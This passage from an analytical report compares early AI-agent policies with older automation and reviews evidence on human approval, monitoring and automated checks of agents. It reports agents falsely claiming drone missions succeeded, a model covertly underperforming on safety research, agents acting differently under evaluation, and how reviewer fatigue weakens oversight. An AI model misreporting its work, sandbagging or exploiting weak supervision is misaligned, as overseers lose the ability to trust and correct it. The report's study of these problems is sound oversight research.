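Limits on individual firms also can't deal with agents at many firms doing the same thing. Fifty firms might each keep an agent within a sensible trading limit, yet all fifty agents might sell the same shares at once. Human traders follow one another too, but Reed and colleagues expect this behaviour to be stronger and faster when agents rely on similar models and data. They note that the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises Britain's financial regulators, recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. Such tests would have to run several firms' agents together to detect this danger, since each agent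 might look harmless alone.

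## Which comparisons do the first AI agent policies use?

Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and AI companies have begun to publish policies specifically for AI agents. Few of these policies mention drones or autopilots. They usually explain how an agent differs from a chatbot, then set duties familiar from older systems, such as approving an action or staying at the controls. A comparison is explicit if the policy names the older system. Otherwise, a reader can only infer it from the similarity of the duties, and the inference may be wrong.

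### Singapore adapts its rules for generative AI

IMDA launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026 and revised it in May, after hearing from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

IMDA explicitly treats generative AI, which produces text or images, as the predecessor of AI agents. It has had an AI governance framework since 2020 and thinks principles such as transparency and fairness still apply. But it tells organisations to work out what those principles mean for a system that can change a customer database or make a payment.

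Human-in-the-loop review needed more adapting than any other duty. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent when many are running. It also considers automation bias a bigger concern with more capable agents, because people tend to trust a system that has worked well before. It therefore asks organisations to require human approval at "significant checkpoints", including high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as payments. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as purchases above a certain amount.

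IMDA also suggests a checkpoint for unusual behaviour, such as a delivery agent choosing a route twice as long as the median. The checkpoint is useful because nobody has to list every dangerous action in advance. But it depends on a record of normal behaviour, which a new agent doesn't have. It also would not be triggered by a fraudulent payment of an ordinary size.

Much of the advice is about making approval more than a formality. Approval requests should be short and state the risk. Editing an agent's plan may work better than accepting or rejecting it whole, and organisations can require reviewers to give written reasons for high-risk decisions. The May version recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without reading it or that the agent is rarely wrong. To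 tell which, a company has to check some of the approved actions separately.

IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default if no supervisor can be reached. Automated cars similarly slow down and stop when the driver doesn't respond, though IMDA doesn't draw that comparison. Waiting is usually safer for an agent than for a car in a motorway lane, but it can still do harm, for instance if a supplier stops deliveries because a payment is held up.

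IMDA also explicitly compares agents with employees. Organisations use identity systems to trace what each employee does, and IMDA wants them to extend these systems to agents. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and people should not give an agent more access than they have themselves. This limit seems sensible, but the same access can carry more risk when an agent has it. A clerk who is allowed to open every supplier's record will probably open a few dozen in a day, whereas an agent could copy all of them in minutes.

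Some companies in IMDA's collection of cases avoid the problem by restricting what the agent does. At the private bank owned by OCBC, a Singaporean banking group, agents read customers' tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on the source of the customers' wealth. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they make no decisions about credit or accepting customers. Rules for advisory software worked because its output had no effect until somebody relied on it. The same is true of the memo, so the bank needs no new theory of oversight, though it gives up some of the time an agent could save.

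IMDA is stricter about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls. It advises organisations not to leave it unsupervised for long periods, which gives people a job much like a monitoring pilot's. This advice is in tension with IMDA's view that continuous oversight is impractical at scale. IMDA may mean that organisations should not widely deploy an agent that still needs that much supervision.

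### The United States begins with identity and security

NIST, the US standards institute, announced its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026. It plans to write voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support open protocols that let agents work together, and research security and how agents prove their identity. The initiative creates no binding duties. By early spring, NIST had asked for comments on agent security and invited companies in finance, health care and education to describe their difficulties.

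NIST introduces agents mainly by what they can do. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) quotes a description of agents that work alone for hours, write code, manage email and shop. A concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, which the law firm Pillsbury summarises, comes closest to explicitly comparing agents with an earlier system. Its title refers to "Software and AI Agent Identity", so it groups agents with conventional programs, which already use credentials to access a company's systems.

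Knowing which agent made a payment is useful and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It is less safe to assume that somebody can choose the right permissions beforehand. IMDA points out that today's systems usually grant fixed permissions and identify one individual at a time. An agent, however, may need different permissions at each stage of a task, work for several people with different levels of access, or create other agents to help it.

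None of NIST's three areas of work is mainly about how well a person can supervise an agent. An agent with a verified identity and valid permissions could still pay the wrong supplier while its supervisor is in a meeting.

### China sorts decisions by who may make them

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese government bodies, led by the internet regulator, issued a policy document called the Implementation Opinions. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines, and much of the document sets out which rules and standards officials should develop. Some of these will be binding. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* reports that Chinese standard setters have drafted safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, and that a mandatory national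 standard is in preparation. The China Software Industry Association had already issued its own standard, *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025).

The document's main idea for oversight is to divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. For the invoice agent, a company might reserve changes to bank details for the finance manager, require authorisation for payments, and let the agent match invoices with deliveries by itself. The document doesn't specify which everyday actions belong in which group. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a translation with commentary, lists some that regulators may have to classify, such as deleting files, emailing customers and approving loans.

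Users also keep the right to know what the agent does and the final say over its autonomous actions. This resembles the law on human representatives, who must stay within the authority their client gave them, although the document doesn't make that comparison. But the agent takes autonomous actions without waiting for the user, so the user often gets a say only after an action has taken effect. Overriding an agent's output under the EU's Article 14 has the same problem.

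The rules for sensitive sectors seem to follow a different predecessor, since they allow for recalls, which come from product safety law. Authorities will decide what agents may be used for in these sectors and can also require filings and testing. Recalls suit software in that a provider can update every copy quickly, as Tesla did with almost all its cars. But recalling an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and a company using the agent may have caused the fault by giving it an unsuitable tool.

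For lower-risk uses, including "daily entertainment and office work", the document relies more on self-assessment and industry rules. An agent that pays invoices does office work but can lose a lot of money. Singapore's criteria, which are what an agent can change and whether anyone could undo it, would probably classify that agent more accurately.

Commentators usually contrast these rules with China's earlier ones for chatbots. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the earlier rules focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection. Geopolitechs describes a move from systems that answer questions to systems that do things. The governance articles don't contain this contrast. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official names phone assistants and cloud-based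 agents as the products concerned, and attributes risks such as unauthorised actions to their autonomy and extensive permissions. The document's warning about addiction and emotional dependence among children and older people does seem to come from chatbots, since these risks arise more from talking to an agent than from letting it act.

Geopolitechs also reports that many Chinese experts think American fears of agents escaping control are exaggerated, because people can still cap agents' spending, limit their computing power and shut them down. Trading firms rely on similar controls, but Knight Capital's unconnected limit shows that the argument holds only if each company implements them properly.

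### Britain has a car law to borrow from

Several regulators have commented on agents, including Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. The ICO treats agents like ordinary software that handles personal data. In a January 2026 report, it said that organisations remain responsible for their agents' compliance with data protection law. This rule works well for agents because the duty falls on the organisation and doesn't require anyone to watch the agent. But it covers only part of the problem, because an agent can order 400 unwanted printers without misusing anyone's personal data.

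A policy brief on agents from the think tank interface calls the UK's Automated Vehicles Act a "valuable parallel" because the Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer. But this happens after officials have decided that the car can drive itself, and no public body makes a similar decision about an agent before a company lets it work alone.

### What the companies compare their agents with

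*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early set of proposals that OpenAI researchers published in December 2023, contrasted agents with image generators and models that only answer questions. Its seven practices included testing whether an agent suits the task, requiring approval for important actions, keeping the agent's activity readable, monitoring it automatically, and making sure somebody can shut the agent down. Most later policies contain some version of these. The researchers doubted that users would have time to read everything an agent did, so they suggested using other AI systems to monitor it.

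In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. The company later merged it into ChatGPT. Operator asked for confirmation before significant actions such as placing an order. On some sensitive sites, such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page.

OpenAI's watch mode works much like the systems that check whether a driver is still supervising a car. This comparison is an inference, but both rely on the assumption that a person who is present is paying attention. Many Tesla drivers satisfied a steering wheel check while looking elsewhere. Someone could also keep the agent's page open and move the mouse now and then while talking on the phone. A camera that tracked the user's eyes would be a better check, though few people would want one on while they read their email. Pausing is less risky for OpenAI's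 agent than for a car, because an agent that stops halfway through an email rarely endangers anyone.

Anthropic's framework for agents, from August 2025, compares an agent to a collaborator who can handle a project while the user does something else. The agent's duties are roughly those of a considerate colleague. It should explain what it is doing, let people stop or redirect it, and leave high-stakes decisions to them. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could read files without asking but needed permission to change them. Users could give it standing permission for routine tasks.

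The comparison assumes that an agent, like a good colleague, knows when to ask. Anthropic itself gave an example where this fails. An agent asked to organise some files might delete what it takes to be duplicates without asking first, because it considers deletion part of the job. Claude Code's permission rule is safer in this respect because it depends on the type of action, not on the agent's judgement of what matters.

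Google's security engineers started from conventional software in their 2025 introduction to secure agents. They wanted every agent to have a clearly identified human controller, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can inspect. They argued that companies need both fixed software limits and defences that rely on an AI model's judgement, because fixed limits are too crude to handle every situation an agent meets and the model-based defences can fail. This resembles the advice drawn from trading controls, but Google also addresses harms that have no price or quantity to check.

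### Is the user still the pilot?

Microsoft made an explicit comparison with aviation when it named its AI products Copilot. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2024), Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft draw lessons from research on flying. Like Bainbridge, they warn that people who rely too much on automation become less vigilant and lose skills. They want the user to remain the pilot, with final control and responsibility, and the AI to have a clearly defined supporting role.

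Their advice fits a product that suggests the next line of code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also calls the copilot label apt for systems that stay in the background until the user calls on them. But a product can change while keeping its name. In October 2025, Singapore's government technology agency gave its developers GitHub Copilot in "Agent Mode", which IMDA describes as able to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Setting such a task and then watching is closer to supervising an autopilot.

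The label "Copilot" also leaves out a real co-pilot's valuable ability to fly the aircraft and question the captain's decisions. An agent may be able to do the work, but whether it will object to a bad instruction depends on how its developer trained it. The label does at least imply that someone else has to be in charge, which many Tesla drivers did not understand from the name "Autopilot".

### Five roles for the user

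Scales of autonomy are the most direct link between policies for agents and rules for vehicles. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for remotely controlling undersea equipment. Later researchers refined that scale, and SAE's levels for cars then showed that regulators could base rules on such a scale. The framework adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed for agents in 2025.

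Feng and colleagues define each level of autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate all five levels with one agent, which has the same model and tools each time and is always asked to research the economic effects of generative AI. Autonomy is therefore a design choice separate from capability.

In that example, the role changes only when the developer redesigns the agent. The invoice agent is a harder test because the finance manager could take on all five roles during one task.

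| Level and role | What the user does | When the finance manager has this role |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and leads the work, with help on request | Settles a disputed bill while the agent finds old emails |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and work, and can take over | Edits the agent's plan and handles the largest suppliers |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but cannot directly take over | Tells the agent which early-payment discounts to accept |
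| 4. Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off important actions | Approves payments above €5,000 |
| 5. Observer | Can read the log or switch the agent off | Goes home while the agent pays small bills and works around every problem alone |

Giving this agent a single level would be misleading, because it operated at level 2 in the afternoon, when the manager made most of the important choices, and at level 5 at night, when nobody was involved. Its software and tools didn't change when the manager went home, so anyone who inspected only those would miss the difference.

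The agent's behavior when nobody answers matters most here. At level 4 it stops at an obstacle it can't resolve and asks for help, while at level 5 it looks for another way. IMDA's advice to deny actions by default would keep the agent at level 4 overnight by making it leave blocked invoices until morning.

Assigning levels to actions would also help, because a supervisor would learn much more from them than from one number for the whole agent. In another of IMDA's cases, the Chinese technology company Tencent does something similar with its coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, the agent can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project, but the system can ask again if a later command looks suspicious, even if it matches a pattern the user has already approved.

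### Why the numbers don't match those for cars

A reader who knows SAE's scale for cars could easily misread the scale for agents. At level 3, the person in a car must be ready to take over on request, while an agent's user may have no way to take over and can only pause the agent, comment or ask for changes. At level 4, a car needs no human backup within its operating conditions, but an agent still needs its user to approve important actions. A legislator who copied a duty from a level on one scale to the same level on the other would assign it to the wrong person.

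Feng and colleagues draw explicit comparisons with safety cases, in which a developer argues with evidence that a system is safe, and with the certificates that identify trustworthy websites. Their main text doesn't compare their levels with those for cars, although other researchers have read the scale that way. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Renewal partly answers the worry that an agent could be running at a different level a week after officials approved it.

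Their proposed test is less convincing. An evaluator first has the agent attempt tasks alone, then adds increasing human help until it succeeds often enough. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed, which can differ from how much it would ask for. A careless agent that never consults anyone might fail alone and succeed only with a human collaborator, so it would score level 2 even though it acts like a level 5 agent in use. A certificate should depend on what the agent does when help is missing, as well as on whether it succeeds.

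The researchers are more careful about inferring risk from an agent's level of autonomy. Suppose one agent can earn money online by itself and another can do so only after a user clicks "approve". The first has more autonomy, but the researchers consider the risks similar if approval is easy to get. They also ask how to stop users from approving everything automatically, and whether an agent with harmful aims could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions, which an autopilot can't do.

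Organisations have changed the scale as they adopted it. IMDA cites it but uses four levels and leaves out the consultant. At IMDA's strictest level, a person approves every action the agent proposes, whereas an operator in the original scale also plans the work. Someone who made the plan is more likely to notice when a step doesn't belong in it. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, uses five levels of its own that also take account of an agent's permissions and data. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review. Before it enables the highest levels, MSD is building software to enforce its policies while the agents run.

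### People who are not the user

All these levels describe the relationship between an agent and its user. *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) explicitly compares agents with automated vehicles and extends the comparison to people other than the user. It starts from research on mixed traffic, in which automated cars share the road with human drivers. An automated car can affect the speed and congestion of the traffic around it, and so affect drivers who never chose to deal with one.

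They describe six kinds of relationship between a person and an agent. The first four come from a survey by Shi and colleagues of 291 papers on how people use generative AI. In a passive relationship, the agent works in the background, for example by filtering a person's notifications. In a deterministic one, it follows a fixed procedure, such as making regular backups. An assistive agent supports the user's work, and a cooperative agent does part of the work with the user.

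Lorente and colleagues add competition and confrontation, which research on cars had covered but the survey hadn't. A coding agent may compete with junior developers for work, and a moderation agent confronts people when it deletes their comments against their will. One agent can have several of these relationships at once, as when a driverless taxi assists its passenger and competes with a taxi driver. The invoice agent might assist the finance manager, compete with a clerk, and confront a supplier whose bill it refuses to pay.

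Most of the policies assume that the user's approval protects everyone. But a manager may be glad that an agent has delayed a payment, while the supplier can't pay its own staff. The manager's approval doesn't protect the supplier, just as a passenger's satisfaction with a fast taxi doesn't protect a cyclist. IMDA partly addresses this by asking organisations to give people who interact with their agents a human contact.

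The six categories are less useful as a basis for rules. The first four mostly describe how somebody uses an agent, while the last two describe a conflict of interests, so the six don't form a single scale. Lorente and colleagues call their framework preliminary and have not yet tested it against agents in use. They also leave open whose interests should count, and by how much, when an agent affects several people. Traffic law settles many such conflicts because every driver has to follow it, but agents and the people they deal with share no set of rules that detailed.

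The researchers' most practical suggestion is that the cautious design of automated cars could help define how agents should behave. Developers have made the cars cautious because the cars can't fully understand the people around them. A cautious invoice agent might pay the undisputed part of a bill and refer the rest to a person before threatening to end the contract.

### The policies side by side

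When official documents explicitly compare agents with earlier systems, they mostly do it to show a difference. Saying that an agent is not a chatbot explains why reading its output isn't enough, but it doesn't show that approving its actions will be enough. The most detailed comparisons with vehicles come from researchers, whose work isn't binding. The policies therefore set out many duties without naming an earlier system that had them, and nobody has had to ask what made those duties work there.

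| Document or product | Predecessor | Borrowed duty | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Generative AI (explicit) | A person reviews important steps | The reviewer will notice a bad one |
| NIST's initiative | Conventional software (partly explicit) | Identify the agent and limit its access | Somebody can set the right permissions in advance |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Human representative (inferred) | Leave the final say to the user | The user finds out in time |
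| China's Implementation Opinions | Consumer product (inferred) | Test and recall | Withdrawing the agent ends the harm |
| interface's policy brief | Self-driving car (explicit) | Move liability to the maker | Somebody has confirmed that the agent can work alone |
| OpenAI's watch mode | Driver monitoring (inferred) | The user stays present | A person who is present is paying attention |
| Anthropic's framework | Human collaborator (explicit) | Ask before high-stakes decisions | The agent recognises them |
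| Google's security principles | Conventional software (explicit) | Limit powers and keep actions visible | Somebody inspects what the limits miss |
| Microsoft's Copilot | Aircraft co-pilot (explicit) | The user stays in charge | The user leads the work and keeps the skill to do it |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Website certificates (explicit) | Certify a maximum level | A test can find the level at which the agent will work |

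## How well do human approval and monitoring of AI agents work?

Most early policies for agents rely on a person to approve important steps or watch the work. This protects people only if the supervisor is paying attention and can understand what the agent is doing in time to intervene, and if the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Researchers have begun to test these assumptions on agents in use. Most of their evidence comes from software development, which accounted for nearly half of the agent activity in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Supervision is probably easier there than in most fields, because programmers can run code to see whether it works and often undo a bad change.

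### What a 97% approval rate means

Users nearly always agree when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission to run a command. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). It suspects that many people approve out of habit.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people read the requests, because 97% of the commands may well be harmless. A researcher also has to know which requests people should have refused. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are willing to refuse some things, but a programmer may reject a sound plan just because they prefer another approach.

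Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a separate AI model examines each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply that people caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so having a tired person review the commands that the check allowed would have added very little.

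The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with access to a company's database. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because customers can leave an agent running for longer if it interrupts them less. A week after publishing the figures, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests wear people down. He pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

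People did much better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven, and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%.

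A third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. In this group, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, 133 of them because a person had approved them.

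Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They saw at most 18 requests, too few to cause much of the decline in attention found in longer vigilance experiments, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among routine ones, which is closer to what supervisors of a mostly reliable agent face. Even with the easier job, Yan's participants who considered every action individually let through about two in five of the unwanted ones.

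Both experiments were short. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over seven months as they reviewed code that agents had proposed for public software projects. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of detailed comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for code written by human programmers in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. The agents' proposals did not get smaller either.

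However, the agents may have improved, since their makers updated them during 2025, and better code would deserve more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality. But approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, whereas a better agent should have received more approvals from new and experienced reviewers alike. Habit is therefore the more likely explanation, though the study doesn't prove it.

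### Do experienced users stop supervising?

Many experienced users stop approving actions one at a time. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

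Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which means they have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Anthropic argues that governments should not require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather they focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene.

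The interruptions suggest that experienced users haven't given up supervising, but not every interruption catches a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, about 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more steering. Anthropic counted how often people stepped in, not how often they should have, so the figures can't show whether watching works better than approving.

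Across the wider range of agents that Anthropic's customers build, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which are also the hardest for a person to follow. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and found that it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

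The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps a distracted supervisor, who doesn't have to notice the problem first. But it works only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

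### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used agents at work. The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They planned with the agent, often dividing a large job into small pieces that they could test separately. They occasionally watched it work, and they reviewed the result.

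The developers rarely watched the agent in real time, and most never looked closely at its reasoning. When they did catch a problem midway, it was hard to correct. One developer found that an agent seldom got back on track after new instructions, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The developers relied instead on later review, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors from the output alone and need to assess the work while it is under way. Relying on later review was fairly reasonable for these developers because their tasks were small and the agents finished quickly, but it would be riskier with an agent that spends all night sending payments.

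Reviewing was hard too. Developers said they understood code less well when they hadn't written it, and each time an agent fixed one fault they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that the developers used to cope:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
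- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because people relied on the agent most in areas where they were least able to notice a mistake. One developer had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Relying on tests is more defensible, but a test covers only the cases somebody thought of, and sometimes the agent writes the tests as well. For example, a test that checks whether every payment matches an invoice would not detect a fake invoice.

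Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an impossible amount of reading, not as laziness. Their sample can't show how common the shortcuts are, because 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had generous resources. The researchers expect people with less experience to find supervision harder.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar weakness in an experiment with 36 people. Participants ran tests and inspected an agent's code but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a great deal. To judge whether a supervisor is likely to catch a serious mistake, a company therefore has to know what the supervisor would need to check, and can't rely on their confidence or a log of the files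 they opened.

### Six seconds for each request

Even the most attentive reviewer can check only so many requests in the time available. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person supervises 20 agents and each makes 30 requests an hour. The reviewer then has 600 requests an hour to check, or six seconds for each without a break. In that time, the reviewer has to remember which task the request belongs to, understand it and decide. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes reviewing every command as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

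Suppose also that six of the 600 requests would do serious harm. The company could give the reviewer more time for each request by sending only a random sample.

| Share reviewed | Requests an hour | Time for each | Harmful requests the reviewer sees in an average hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | 6 seconds | 6 |
| 50% | 300 | 12 seconds | 3 |
| 10% | 60 | 1 minute | 0.6 |
| 2% | 12 | 5 minutes | 0.12 |

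A reviewer who spends a minute on each request has time to look up an order or call a supplier, but can check only 60 of the 600 requests an hour. If those 60 were chosen at random, even a perfect reviewer would stop only 0.6 harmful requests an hour, and more than five would go ahead unseen. A reviewer who looked at all 600 and caught 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop about 0.8 an hour.

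The result changes if the company selects the requests well. Suppose an automated check sends the reviewer the same 60 requests an hour, including 89% of the harmful ones. About 5.3 harmful requests would then reach the reviewer each hour, and a reviewer who caught only half would still stop more than two. But any harmful requests the check missed would go through without review. The 89% figure may be too optimistic, since it comes from commands that researchers had made clearly dangerous. On 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, an earlier version of the check missed 17%, and Anthropic warned that it was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

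As with drones, no single ratio of agents to people would suit every job. The right ratio depends on how many requests the agents make and how hard each one is to judge.

### One researcher and dozens of agents

Two mathematical projects from 2026 seem to contradict this arithmetic. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under a single researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents finished the work in 24 days under the direction of its staff.

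Nobody could have read and approved every step at that speed, but a proof checker made this unnecessary. The checker is a conventional program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects a faulty step however convincing the agent's explanation is, and the agents can try again because a failed step does no harm. People still have to check that the theorem in the computer is the one they meant to prove, but that takes far less reading than checking the proof.

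The finance manager with 200 unpaid invoices has no program that can fully verify the agent's work. Software can confirm that a payment matches an order, but not that the goods were satisfactory or that a supplier's complaint is fair. A wrong payment also does damage before anyone can ask the agent to try again. The mathematical projects are good evidence that one person can direct dozens of agents when a program can verify the result, but they provide little evidence of how many agents a manager can supervise when the only check is the manager's own judgement.

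### When an agent reports on itself

An AI agent's supervisor often has only the agent's own account of its work. When the invoice agent writes that it has paid every correct bill, that statement comes from the same model that did the work. A pilot, by contrast, can check the aircraft's height on an instrument that measures air pressure. The instrument may be faulty, as Air France 447's speed probes were, but its reading doesn't come from the autopilot.

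Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, measured how often such reports are wrong. They had language models fly drones by sending commands through a server, in more than 1,000 simulated flights and 27 real ones inside netted cages. They used a flight recorder and other logs that the models could not alter to determine whether each mission had succeeded. Of 1,037 flights, 124 failed, and in 62 of those the model told the operator that the mission had succeeded. One model declared its mission complete alongside a position reading that put the drone 1,209 metres from its launch point.

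The researchers read all 62 transcripts to find out why. In five cases, their own server had wrongly reported to the model that the mission was complete. In 23, the server's message was true but misleading. Most often, it returned the word "success" when the drone had accepted a command to move, and the model treated this as confirmation that the drone had arrived. In the other 34 cases, nothing the server had sent supported the claim.

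Better messages could therefore prevent some of the false reports. The invoice agent could make the same mistake if the bank's software answered "accepted" and the transfer failed an hour later. But no wording of the server's messages would have prevented the 34 unsupported claims. Because most of the flights succeeded, an operator who believed every report would usually have been right despite missing half the failures, which makes it easy to stop checking.

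The remedy is to take the status from the system that holds it. The finance manager should get the list of completed payments from the bank and compare it with the agent's summary. Ramos Silva and Burke followed the same principle when they used AI agents to write the software and run the flights. They checked each agent's output against flight recordings, server logs and other primary records before accepting it.

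An agent may also give a false report for reasons other than a misunderstanding. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research than on comparable tasks. This differs from behaving well only when watched, but it also undermines the assumption that a system's performance in one setting is a fair guide to its performance in another.

Autopilot rules deal with broken sensors, software faults and slow pilots, but not with an autopilot that flies less accurately because of the purpose of the flight. An autopilot receives no information about that purpose, so engineers can use a test flight with empty seats to learn how it will hold its course with passengers. But an agent's instructions usually describe what the work is for, and the description can affect the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite research suggesting that agents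 may behave differently in real use than in evaluations.

Approving each action gives little protection against covertly poor work, because every step can look harmless. If an agent held back while searching for savings, a manager would see only that it searched and found few. To find out that it could have found more, someone would have to give it similar tasks with different stated purposes and compare the results, using a measure that doesn't come from the agent.

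### Designing better checkpoints

The evidence against constant approval supports asking people to approve fewer, more important actions. Large agent platforms are already moving this way, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Amazon's platform lets a person correct the details of a proposed action as well as approve it. Microsoft told American officials that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. Both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

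These companies sell agents and would like fewer interruptions, but their argument is good because frequent requests can lead people to remove the safeguard altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. For those users, the realistic choice was between a few important checkpoints and none.

The advantage of reviewing a plan is that it is easy to change before work begins. The 39% rejection rate at least suggests that people engage with plans more than with single commands. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that somebody who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one action. The plan "pay the 120 matching invoices" may be sensible even if one of the account numbers is wrong. Reviewing the plan works best together with a check on each payment, and the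 finished work still needs review because an approved plan doesn't show what the agent actually did.

Automated checks suit repetitive reviewing because fatigue doesn't affect them. Anthropic's check caught dangerous commands at about the same rate however long a session lasted. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and users weren't randomly assigned to the two methods. Yan's automated reviewer let through nearly half of the unwanted actions, so an automated check isn't necessarily reliable.

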